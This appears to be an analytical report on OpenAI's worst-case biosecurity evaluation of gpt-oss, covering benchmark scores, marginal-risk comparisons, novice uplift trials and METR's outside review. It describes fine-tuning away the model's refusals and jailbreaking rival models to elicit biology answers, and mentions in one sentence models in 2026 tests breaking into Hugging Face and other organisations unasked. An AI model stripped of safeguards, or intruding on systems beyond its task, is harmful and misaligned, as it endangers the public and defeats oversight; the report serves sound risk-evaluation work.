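| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about every stage of creating a biological threat | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | – | about 20% |
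| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things specialists know but rarely write down | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | – | 63% or 80% |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 108 | 42% or 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Biologists working for OpenAI | 52 | 36.4% |
| Virology Troubleshooting | Working out why virology experiments failed | SecureBio | 101 | 22% |
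| Human Pathogen Capabilities | Knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens | SecureBio | – | – |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities | Knowledge of common laboratory methods | SecureBio | 200 | – |
| World-class Biology | Rare expertise that few biologists have | SecureBio | 70 | – |

A person could answer some of the tacit knowledge questions only by contacting the right researchers, and others only by having tried the procedure. ProtocolQA was originally multiple choice, but OpenAI made it harder by asking for short written answers. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the new version, and twelve others took TroubleshootingBench.

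Two of the tests have two baselines because the experts' performance can be summarised in more than one way. On the tacit knowledge test, an expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four-fifths of the group, scored 63 per cent. The consensus baseline, which scores the experts' most common answer to each question, was higher, at 80 per cent, because pooling answers cancels many individual mistakes. A model that scores 70 per cent has therefore beaten most of the individual experts but not their consensus.

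OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about the 54 per cent figure on ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it the consensus baseline and gives the median expert score as 42 per cent. This doesn't affect the result, because every model scored below the median expert.

The model card reports an earlier virology test of 350 questions, on which every model beat the human average of 40 per cent. Wallace and colleagues replaced it with SecureBio's updated version, using only the 101 questions that don't need images because gpt-oss cannot read them. The experts' 22 per cent comes from the original set, which included images, so it is only a rough guide to how they would have done on these 101.

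### The scores

The next table gives the results of the four main tests, in per cent, as Wallace and colleagues report them. "Fully altered" refers to the model with its refusals removed, a browser added, and further training in biology.

| Model | Browser | Alteration | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | None | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
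| gpt-oss-120b | No | Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Refusals removed | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Fully altered | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | Refusals removed | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | No | None | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | No | None | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | No | None | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

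The last three are open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Their Gryphon scores include answers that OpenAI got with jailbreaks or repeated attempts.

Compared with experts, the models were strong on knowledge and weak on troubleshooting. On Gryphon, every model that answered scored more than three times the expert baseline, so the test can no longer show whether a model falls short of an expert. All the models beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge, though none reached the consensus. On ProtocolQA, the fully altered gpt-oss scored about half the 54 per cent baseline, and on TroubleshootingBench it scored more than ten points below the experts' 36.4 per cent.

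The rows for gpt-oss show what each alteration contributed. Removing the refusals raised the Gryphon score from zero to 62.5 and hardly changed the scores on tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. The browser then added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on Gryphon, 3.1 on ProtocolQA and 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench. The final stage of training added 0.3, 4.6, 2.6 and 1.1 points on the same tests, about as much as the browser on all but tacit knowledge.

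The paper's summary credits most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and browsing, which is true for three of the tests but not for ProtocolQA. On that test, the model was still slightly below its original score after both steps, and only the final training took it higher. Even so, the helpful-only model with a browser came within five points of OpenAI's best result on every test. The paper doesn't make clear whether that version had received extra practice in browsing, which would be harder for an attacker to copy than the browser itself.

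The training to remove refusals may also have slightly damaged the model. Its ProtocolQA score fell by four points, and refusals can't explain the drop because OpenAI found none on this test. But four points is about four questions out of 108, so the drop could be due to chance.

The model card's figures are not exactly comparable with these. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the version OpenAI released. For the card's long-form biology questions, all versions of gpt-oss had a browser, including the unaltered one.

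The documents also differ on whether gpt-oss or o3 did better on tacit knowledge. The paper's text puts the fully altered gpt-oss one point ahead, but its chart puts it 1.2 points behind, and the model card also shows o3 in the lead. Zhang follows the chart. A difference this small is best read as a tie, but its direction determines whether gpt-oss beat o3 on one of the main tests or on none.

### Using o3 to judge absolute risk

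OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability in biology. If the altered gpt-oss is no better than o3 at the relevant skills, it should also be below High. This comparison can be used to judge absolute risk without running an experiment in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help.

The argument depends on the two troubleshooting tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where the altered gpt-oss scored 11 and 6.5 points below o3. The two models were within about a point of each other on tacit knowledge and Gryphon. Someone who thought knowledge mattered more than troubleshooting could conclude from the same table that the altered gpt-oss had caught up with o3.

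SecureBio's tests make the gap look smaller. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 when averaged over SecureBio's four tests. According to the model card, which also covers manual probing and tasks for AI agents, SecureBio found the altered model less reliable and less thorough than o3. Both findings can be true, since a model can match another on short questions and still do worse on longer work.

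For this purpose, it is appropriate that gpt-oss received extra biology training and o3 did not. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High without such training, and an attacker can train gpt-oss but not o3. Training o3 as well would have meant comparing gpt-oss with a stronger model, and OpenAI had not judged whether that model would still be below High.

Any mistake OpenAI made in assessing o3 carries over to the comparison. The comparison also doesn't show how far the altered gpt-oss is below the High threshold, because o3 could have been far below it or just under it, and OpenAI has not published a full set of scores that would show which. Comparing gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High in biology, would have helped. The case would be stronger if the altered gpt-oss had scored close to o3 and far below ChatGPT Agent than if all three had scored close together.

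Any ability that OpenAI failed to bring out of gpt-oss also counts fully against this conclusion. If better training could add 11 points on ProtocolQA, the model would match o3. It would need almost 26 more points to reach the 54 per cent baseline, which seems a lot given that all the alterations together added less than two.

### Using open models to judge marginal risk

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with models an attacker could already use, including closed ones, to estimate what the release would add. They used a helpful-only o3 as a generous estimate of what someone could get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Since gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 or behind it, the release would add little for an attacker who could do this freely. But a host can detect such attempts and close the account, so other downloadable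 models are the closer comparison.

An attacker can choose a different model for each task, so the right comparison on each test is with the best other model available. The table below shows gpt-oss's lead over that model in percentage points. A negative number means gpt-oss scored lower.

| Test | Best open rival | gpt-oss with only its refusals removed | gpt-oss fully altered |
|---|---|---|---|
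| Tacit knowledge | Kimi K2 | −7.6 | +1.1 |
| Gryphon | Qwen 3 Thinking | −14.3 | −5.3 |
| ProtocolQA | DeepSeek R1-0528 | −1.3 | +4.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | DeepSeek R1-0528 | +5.3 | +7.3 |

According to the model card, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss on most of the tests. This is clearly true of the tacit knowledge and Gryphon tests. On ProtocolQA the gap was 4.4 points, or about five questions, which may or may not count as close. The claim isn't true of TroubleshootingBench, where Wallace and colleagues found that even the unaltered gpt-oss beat competing models by a statistically significant margin.

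The lead on TroubleshootingBench is about four questions out of 52. A single attempt at 52 questions could score 25.0 or 26.9 per cent but not 25.7, so OpenAI presumably averaged several attempts or gave partial credit. Averaging makes the result less dependent on a lucky answer, but it can't show whether the lead would hold on 52 different questions.

### The rivals' hidden ability

The comparison is unequal because the fully altered gpt-oss had a browser and special training, and the other models had neither. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

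This doesn't automatically mean that they overestimated how far ahead gpt-oss was, because they may have underestimated gpt-oss as well. Suppose that the best possible attack would add *g* points to the altered gpt-oss and *r* points to its rival. Then

true gap = measured gap + *g* − *r*.

The measured gap is too large only if the rival has more hidden points (*r*) than gpt-oss (*g*). On TroubleshootingBench, the measured gap is 7.3 points. If the rival has 5 hidden points and gpt-oss has 2, the true gap is 4.3. If those numbers are reversed, the true gap is 10.3, and the release adds more than OpenAI thought.

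Of the two, *r* is probably greater, at least on the knowledge tests. OpenAI had already obtained the gains from browsing and biology training for gpt-oss, so *g* includes only the gains that remained after that. For the rivals, *r* includes the gains from browsing and biology training plus whatever a better attack would add. On Gryphon, *r* also includes any accuracy the rivals lost to the jailbreaks.

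SecureBio's tests provide some evidence about browsing, because they included DeepSeek R1 with web access. The altered gpt-oss still scored about three to five points higher on average, so a browser alone did not raise R1 to the same level. However, R1 had no biology training, and OpenAI notes that the software used to give it a browser made the comparison less certain.

The third column of the table above compares the models on more equal terms. None had a browser or extra biology training, and OpenAI had dealt with the refusals of all four, though by different methods. gpt-oss trailed the best rival on three of the four tests. The final gaps would be the same as in this column if each rival gained as many points from a browser and biology training as gpt-oss did. They might not, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse, and a model without that training might benefit less from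 the same tool.

TroubleshootingBench is different because gpt-oss led there before anyone altered it, so unequal treatment can't have produced that lead. It may have widened the gap, though, from about five points to seven.

Wallace and colleagues respond to the concern about fairness by saying that they couldn't carry out malicious fine-tuning on every comparison model. They add that most of the differences in treatment probably favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still scored higher really is more capable. This is a good answer for Gryphon, where two rivals won despite their handicap, but it doesn't help where gpt-oss won. For the release decision, though, exaggerating gpt-oss's lead is a cautious error, because if the exaggerated lead is small, the true lead is even smaller.

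The same error is less reassuring about open-weight models in general, because if the rivals had a lot of hidden ability, an attacker in August 2025 already had more help available than OpenAI's table suggests. Altering just one rival with the same data and methods would have given an estimate of *r*. Connecting all three to a browser would have taken fewer resources and would probably have removed much of the uncertainty about tacit knowledge.

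Scores also don't measure everything that makes a released model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the released gpt-oss-120b answered 78 per cent wrongly without a browser. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for the three open rivals, so the comparison can't show whether gpt-oss would give wrong answers more often than they would.

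In the first version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they say the results led them to believe that the release would do limited new harm. That conclusion goes a little further than the tests, which measured capability on mostly harmless questions.

### Two new rivals during the test

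OpenAI initially used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison. It later added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out during the work. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so its tests include only the DeepSeek model of these three.

On the four main tests, the fully altered gpt-oss led R1 by an average of about 4.0 points. It was ahead by 7.0 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, and behind by 2.9 on Gryphon. Against the best of the three rivals on each test, its average lead falls to 1.9 points. By this measure, the new rivals had roughly halved the marginal risk of the release in a few weeks, without any change to gpt-oss.

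All of the change came from the two knowledge tests. Neither new model did better than R1 at troubleshooting, so the leads on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench stayed the same. The model card nevertheless cites the two models as confirmation that gpt-oss does not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. Their results support that claim for knowledge, but an advance would matter most in troubleshooting, where all the models still fell short of experts.

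The baseline also changes over time, so the comparison depends on when a model is released. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a month or two earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance. Zhang warns more generally that marginal risk can mislead because developers need a shared baseline for it, which is often hard to establish.

### How small steps add up

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small advances can add up to a large one, and the order of releases can matter as much as the pace of progress.

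Suppose High corresponds to 50 points on some test, the best open model scores 30, and developers consider an advance of up to 5 points acceptably small. Four developers finish new models in the same month.

| New model | Score | Lead over the best open model at the start of the month | Lead if the weaker new models come out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 45 | 15 | 5 |
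| D | 50 | 20 | 5 |

If all four developers compare their models with what is available at the start of the month, only A passes. If they release the same models a week apart, starting with the weakest, all four pass and the last one, D, reaches High. Every developer has reported its lead accurately in both cases, but the developer of D can make an unacceptable release acceptable by waiting three weeks.

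Measurement error makes this worse. With confidence intervals as wide as some of OpenAI's, each developer in the example could describe its lead as within the margin of error, even though the four leads would add up to 20 points.

Before gpt-oss was released, the best score by an open model on TroubleshootingBench was 18.4 per cent, 18 points below the experts' 36.4 per cent. The altered gpt-oss scored 7.3 points higher than that model, closing about two-fifths of the gap. Two more gains of the same size would take an open model to 40.3 per cent, past the score that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold on this test, although passing one threshold wouldn't by itself make a model High. If the earlier open models could do more than their scores showed, the real gain was smaller.

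Wallace and colleagues accept this objection and add that if AI keeps improving at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach High. An absolute threshold would stop D in the example regardless of the order of release. Another option is to measure every release against the best open model on a fixed date, so that the total advance since then is counted, not just the latest step. Someone would have to choose the date and how much total advance to accept, which is much the same problem as choosing an absolute threshold.

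A defender of marginal risk can reply that the comparison is accurate at each step, since withholding D once C is public denies an attacker only 5 points. That is a fair argument about D alone, but if all developers followed it as a policy, open models could reach any level as long as they got there gradually.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The competing models that OpenAI used in August 2025 are now old, and Zhang mentions two successors. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests and about as high as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, achieved the best results of any model at the time in searching and browsing the web as an agent. This skill is particularly relevant because browsing had given gpt-oss one of its largest gains.

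Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A later comparison suggests a shorter gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability. Z.ai has since released GLM 5.3, one of the models in the CyberDualEval tests.

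These delays also help in estimating absolute risk. OpenAI published its assessment of ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology, in July 2025. If open-weight models follow about six to twelve months behind, they would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. This estimate is rough because the delay is based on general ability, and a model can match a closed one on biological knowledge but trail it in troubleshooting, as gpt-oss did. But it fits the RAND team's finding that several open-weight models were close to frontier models in its biosecurity tests.

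A developer preparing an open-weight release in late 2026 therefore faces a different comparison from OpenAI's. The marginal risk may well look small because capable open models are already easy to get. Showing that the altered model stays below High is likely to be much harder, and scoring below o3 would no longer be a realistic goal for a leading model.

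## What the scores say about real attacks

Scoring above o3, or above most biologists, shows only that a model can answer questions. To conclude that releasing the model would lead to harm, an evaluator has to assume that an attack needs the tested skill, that a real person could get the same help from the model, and that this person could do everything else the attack involves.

### From a score to an attack

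Most of OpenAI's biology tests are proxy evaluations that each measure a single skill. SecureBio deliberately builds each of its tests to measure one specific capability, then combines several to cover one route of attack, as its speaker explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Guerra of RAND points out that an attacker also has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. She considers that whole path very hard to test, so researchers rely on tests of parts of it.

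Suppose an attack has five independent stages, and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. A model that raises one stage to 90 per cent raises the total to about 6 per cent. A model that raises every stage to 70 per cent gives a smaller gain per stage, but it raises the total to about 17 per cent. Tests of individual skills don't directly show how widely a model helps across an attack.

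Tests resemble real attacks more closely in cybersecurity than in other fields because both take place on computers. During tests in 2026, models broke into Hugging Face and other organisations although nobody had asked them to, which showed that models can use cybersecurity skills against real systems.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together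 resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them procedures or told them which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, against five in the other group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval is very wide. AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6.

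Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis gives 1.32 for the whole core sequence, so the gain doesn't compound from one task to the next.

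The tasks were harder than expected, which left the trial too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

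In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Even specialists seem to find it hard to judge how much a capable model will help someone with laboratory work.

### What the trial implies for gpt-oss

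Participants in the AI group could use o3, the model that OpenAI compared with the altered gpt-oss, as well as Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The altered gpt-oss was worse than o3 at troubleshooting and can't read images, which 60 per cent of the AI group uploaded, so it would probably have helped these novices no more than the models they had. The control group is also a fair match for the baseline in OpenAI's definition of High, because it had the internet without AI, which is close to what a novice could use in 2021.

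The match with OpenAI's simulated attack is looser. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, but switching these off doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model's weights. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI. They didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, so even those who succeeded didn't show they could carry out a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

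### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on physical skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had also given a lot of wrong advice.

A team from SecureBio and RAND studied one task in which participants had to choose a design on a computer before carrying it out by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Of these, 12 finished the task, which suggested that only about 21 per cent of people with a correct plan could carry it out. But many had requested several options, and their notebooks showed that they used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a design that could have worked, so the success rate among people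 with a workable plan was 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. If all of them had used a workable design and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people with good designs may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, better advice could have considerably increased the number who finished.

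Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly do some design work themselves, so the user has fewer chances to misunderstand or misapply the advice. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much a model released in late 2026 could help a novice.

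### Other studies of novices

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The problems included three of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

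But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Testing a model by itself can therefore overstate what a novice could do with it, even when the task involves no laboratory work.

The participants in this study used ordinary models with their safeguards in place, and 89.6 per cent reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. Removing refusals might therefore not have added much for these questions. One of the tools, Gemini Deep Research, could also search the web, though participants could use it only once an hour.

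A third set of results is harder to reconcile with the laboratory trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet. Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the difference from the trial. The Institute also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but that statement alone doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it.

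The most direct check on OpenAI's method would be to give novices an altered open-weight model with a browser and watch them work in a laboratory. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this. Such a trial would be slow. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles. That trial's results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended, when the models it tested were no longer the best available. A developer could still run a trial on a released model to learn how well its test scores had predicted how much it helps people in practice.

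### Low scores and high scores

An attack fails if it requires a skill that neither the model nor its user has. A low score on a good test of that skill is therefore strong evidence that the model won't make the attack possible. Even with the skill, an attack could fail for many other reasons, so a high score is weaker evidence of danger.

Suppose 20 out of 100 tested models could give a novice substantial help with an attack. Nearly all of those 20 would score high, but so would many of the other 80, because they have the skill being tested even though they lack something else needed to give that help.

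| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Could help substantially | 19 | 1 |
| Could not | 48 | 32 |
| Share that could help | 28% | 3% |

Before the test, each of these models had a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A high score raises that chance only to 28 per cent, while a low score cuts it to 3 per cent.

A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators elicited the model's abilities well. Suppose they did this poorly, and only 12 of the 20 dangerous models scored high while the other 80 models scored as before. Of the 40 low scorers, 8 would then be dangerous. That is 20 per cent, the same share as before the test, so a low score would be no evidence that a model is safe.

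A model that fails a test might still give good advice to an experienced user. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested AI agents in *LabBench*, published by the start-up Gamow Labs. They gave the agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good choice, which suggests that even leading models can't yet run a research project unaided. But one-sentence hints could bring out the missing knowledge, and a user with enough experience could supply those hints.

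An attacker may also already have skills the model lacks, or learn them elsewhere. The novices in the laboratory trial learned techniques from videos, and a trained biologist would already know them. The altered gpt-oss's low troubleshooting scores are therefore more reassuring about novices than about experts.

The clearest example of a misleading high score is o3's. METR notes that the model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices with access to it did no better at the core laboratory sequence than novices without it. Part of the reason may be that experts write the test questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A novice may leave out an important detail and fail to notice a wrong answer.

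High scores mean more when the test is hard and resembles real work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions no longer help distinguish between models. Recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real risks, so high scores on those tasks deserve more attention. Developers are also trying to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

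### Misuse of hosted models

Companies that host models can see some of the misuse that evaluators try to simulate. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted over about the previous eight months. In five cases, working scientists had used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic said the cases were evidence of what its models could do, but it couldn't show that anyone would use the work for weapons or say that the scientists intended harm.

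These cases support the worry that models can help with dangerous biology, but their users are not the novices that OpenAI's High threshold is about. A model with broad knowledge and weak practical advice may be more useful to a scientist, who can recognise a bad suggestion, than to a novice. Anthropic gave older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, lighter safeguards because its tests had found that they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It says this is no longer true of its newer models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. A developer of open-weight models that tests only whether they help novices could miss this change.

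There is more evidence of misuse in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Wallace and colleagues had expected this in cybersecurity.

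In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse by March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. Tests on simulated networks are therefore more informative about these users than capture-the-flag puzzles, in which someone else has already set the goal.

### Misuse of altered open-weight models

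Misuse of models that companies host can't show how often people misuse altered open-weight models, because no company can monitor the altered models. The best-documented misuse of altered open models is the production of synthetic child abuse images, which is little evidence of whether a text model could help someone make a weapon.

Terrorism researchers disagree about how much to infer from the limited evidence. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* repeats the criticism that many claims in this area rest on speculative worst cases instead of demonstrated use, and predicts that AI's effects will build up gradually. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, is more worried about open-weight models with their safeguards removed. It also sees no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to people who ask for help with terrorism.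 In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* described the first major AI-enabled attack as yet to happen and made nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

The lack of such an attack so far is only weak evidence that the simulations exaggerate the danger. If a release raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a year without an attack would still be 99 per cent likely, compared with 99.9 per cent if the developer had kept the weights private. This tenfold increase in risk could go unnoticed for decades. Smaller incidents would probably reveal the problem sooner, such as police finding altered models on the computers of people arrested while planning attacks.

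## Outside review, and what other developers report

Evidence from real attacks arrives slowly, so for now most people can judge a worst-case estimate only from the developer's own report. The developer also ran the test and wanted to release the model. Outsiders can check its work before the release if it shows them unpublished material. After the release, anyone can download the weights and try the same attack, but their version would probably be weaker without OpenAI's training software and private data. Casper and colleagues say that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing.

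### What the reviewers saw

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a rehearsal of malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini. METR also saw transcripts of the altered o4-mini taking the tests. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour, according to OpenAI's model card.

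Because the reviewers commented on a trial run, OpenAI could still change the main experiment. The drawback is that the trial run used a different model. METR later relied on the published paper to judge OpenAI's changes, and did not train or test an altered gpt-oss itself. SecureBio did test an altered gpt-oss, so it helped produce the results as well as review the method.

OpenAI also limited the scope to recommendations that would improve elicitation or add tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. An eight-week laboratory trial with novices would have been out of scope, however useful. METR says it did not assess the model's overall capability or the merits of releasing the weights, so its review is not an approval of the release.

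METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked for one material cut, a mention of differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The cut came in METR's discussion of how OpenAI decides that a model is High, the most disputed part of the review, so readers know that the paper changed in some relevant way but not how.

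### Counting the recommendations

OpenAI reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had labelled high-urgency. METR made 17 of the 22 and labelled 6 of them high-urgency. METR's own count of what OpenAI implemented is below.

| Type of recommendation | All: made | All: implemented | High-urgency: made | High-urgency: implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
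| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

In its text, however, METR says OpenAI incorporated 9 of the 17. METR probably reached 9 by counting a request that it classes as partially addressed and leaves out of the table's totals.

The two organisations' figures are also hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made only five between them, yet six of the 12 high-urgency ones must have come from someone other than METR. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or counted one as high-urgency because a second reviewer had labelled it that way. The appendix to its model card also lists only ten implemented recommendations instead of eleven.

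A bigger gap is that OpenAI declined eleven recommendations but published its reasons for only the three high-urgency ones. METR says OpenAI told it the reasons for the decisions on METR's recommendations, but the public can't weigh those reasons.

### METR's six high-urgency requests

Two of the six requests concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using. The fourth was ProtocolQA, so a mistake in it could have changed how OpenAI rated a model.

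METR first asked for more checks on whether ProtocolQA's results were reliable. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also confirmed that the model never refused the questions, and added TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures. The new test was probably the most valuable result of the review, because without it the claim that models still trailed experts at troubleshooting would have depended heavily on a test that had already needed correcting.

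The second request was to fine-tune the model on material more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the exercises in finding errors that o3 had inserted. The final stage of training, which included these exercises, helped only a little.

METR also asked for plots showing how biology and cybersecurity scores changed as the model got more computation or more attempts at test time. OpenAI says it added plots for both fields. METR found them for only one test but still counted the request as implemented. Readers therefore have less evidence than OpenAI's summary suggests for judging whether scores had levelled off in both fields.

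In a fourth request, METR asked what OpenAI assumed about the computing power, expertise and data of low-resource attackers. METR accepted the paper's description of its threat model as an answer. But the attacker described there has strong machine-learning skills and perhaps millions of dollars, which is low-resource only compared with a company like OpenAI. In the model card, OpenAI says it left cost estimates for later. Neither document separately describes what someone with a few thousand dollars could do.

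The fifth request, for refusal rates before and after training, produced the scores for gpt-oss with only its refusals removed.

METR's remaining request was that OpenAI provide clear criteria for classing a model as High and explain why it chose those criteria and included ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measures the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. OpenAI did not publish the criteria.

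### What OpenAI declined to do

One of the three high-urgency recommendations that OpenAI turned down was to use a stronger scaffold in all its tests, one that has the model produce several candidate answers and keeps the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly done such experiments elsewhere and expected little from rerunning everything. The cybersecurity results support that expectation, since the improved scaffold added little there. They are weaker evidence about biology, where the model failed at different things.

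Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. That is reasonable if troubleshooting is what novices most need help with. But ProtocolQA was the only biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A sceptic could say that OpenAI chose to keep the test that held its models below High, and only criteria fixed in advance could settle the matter.

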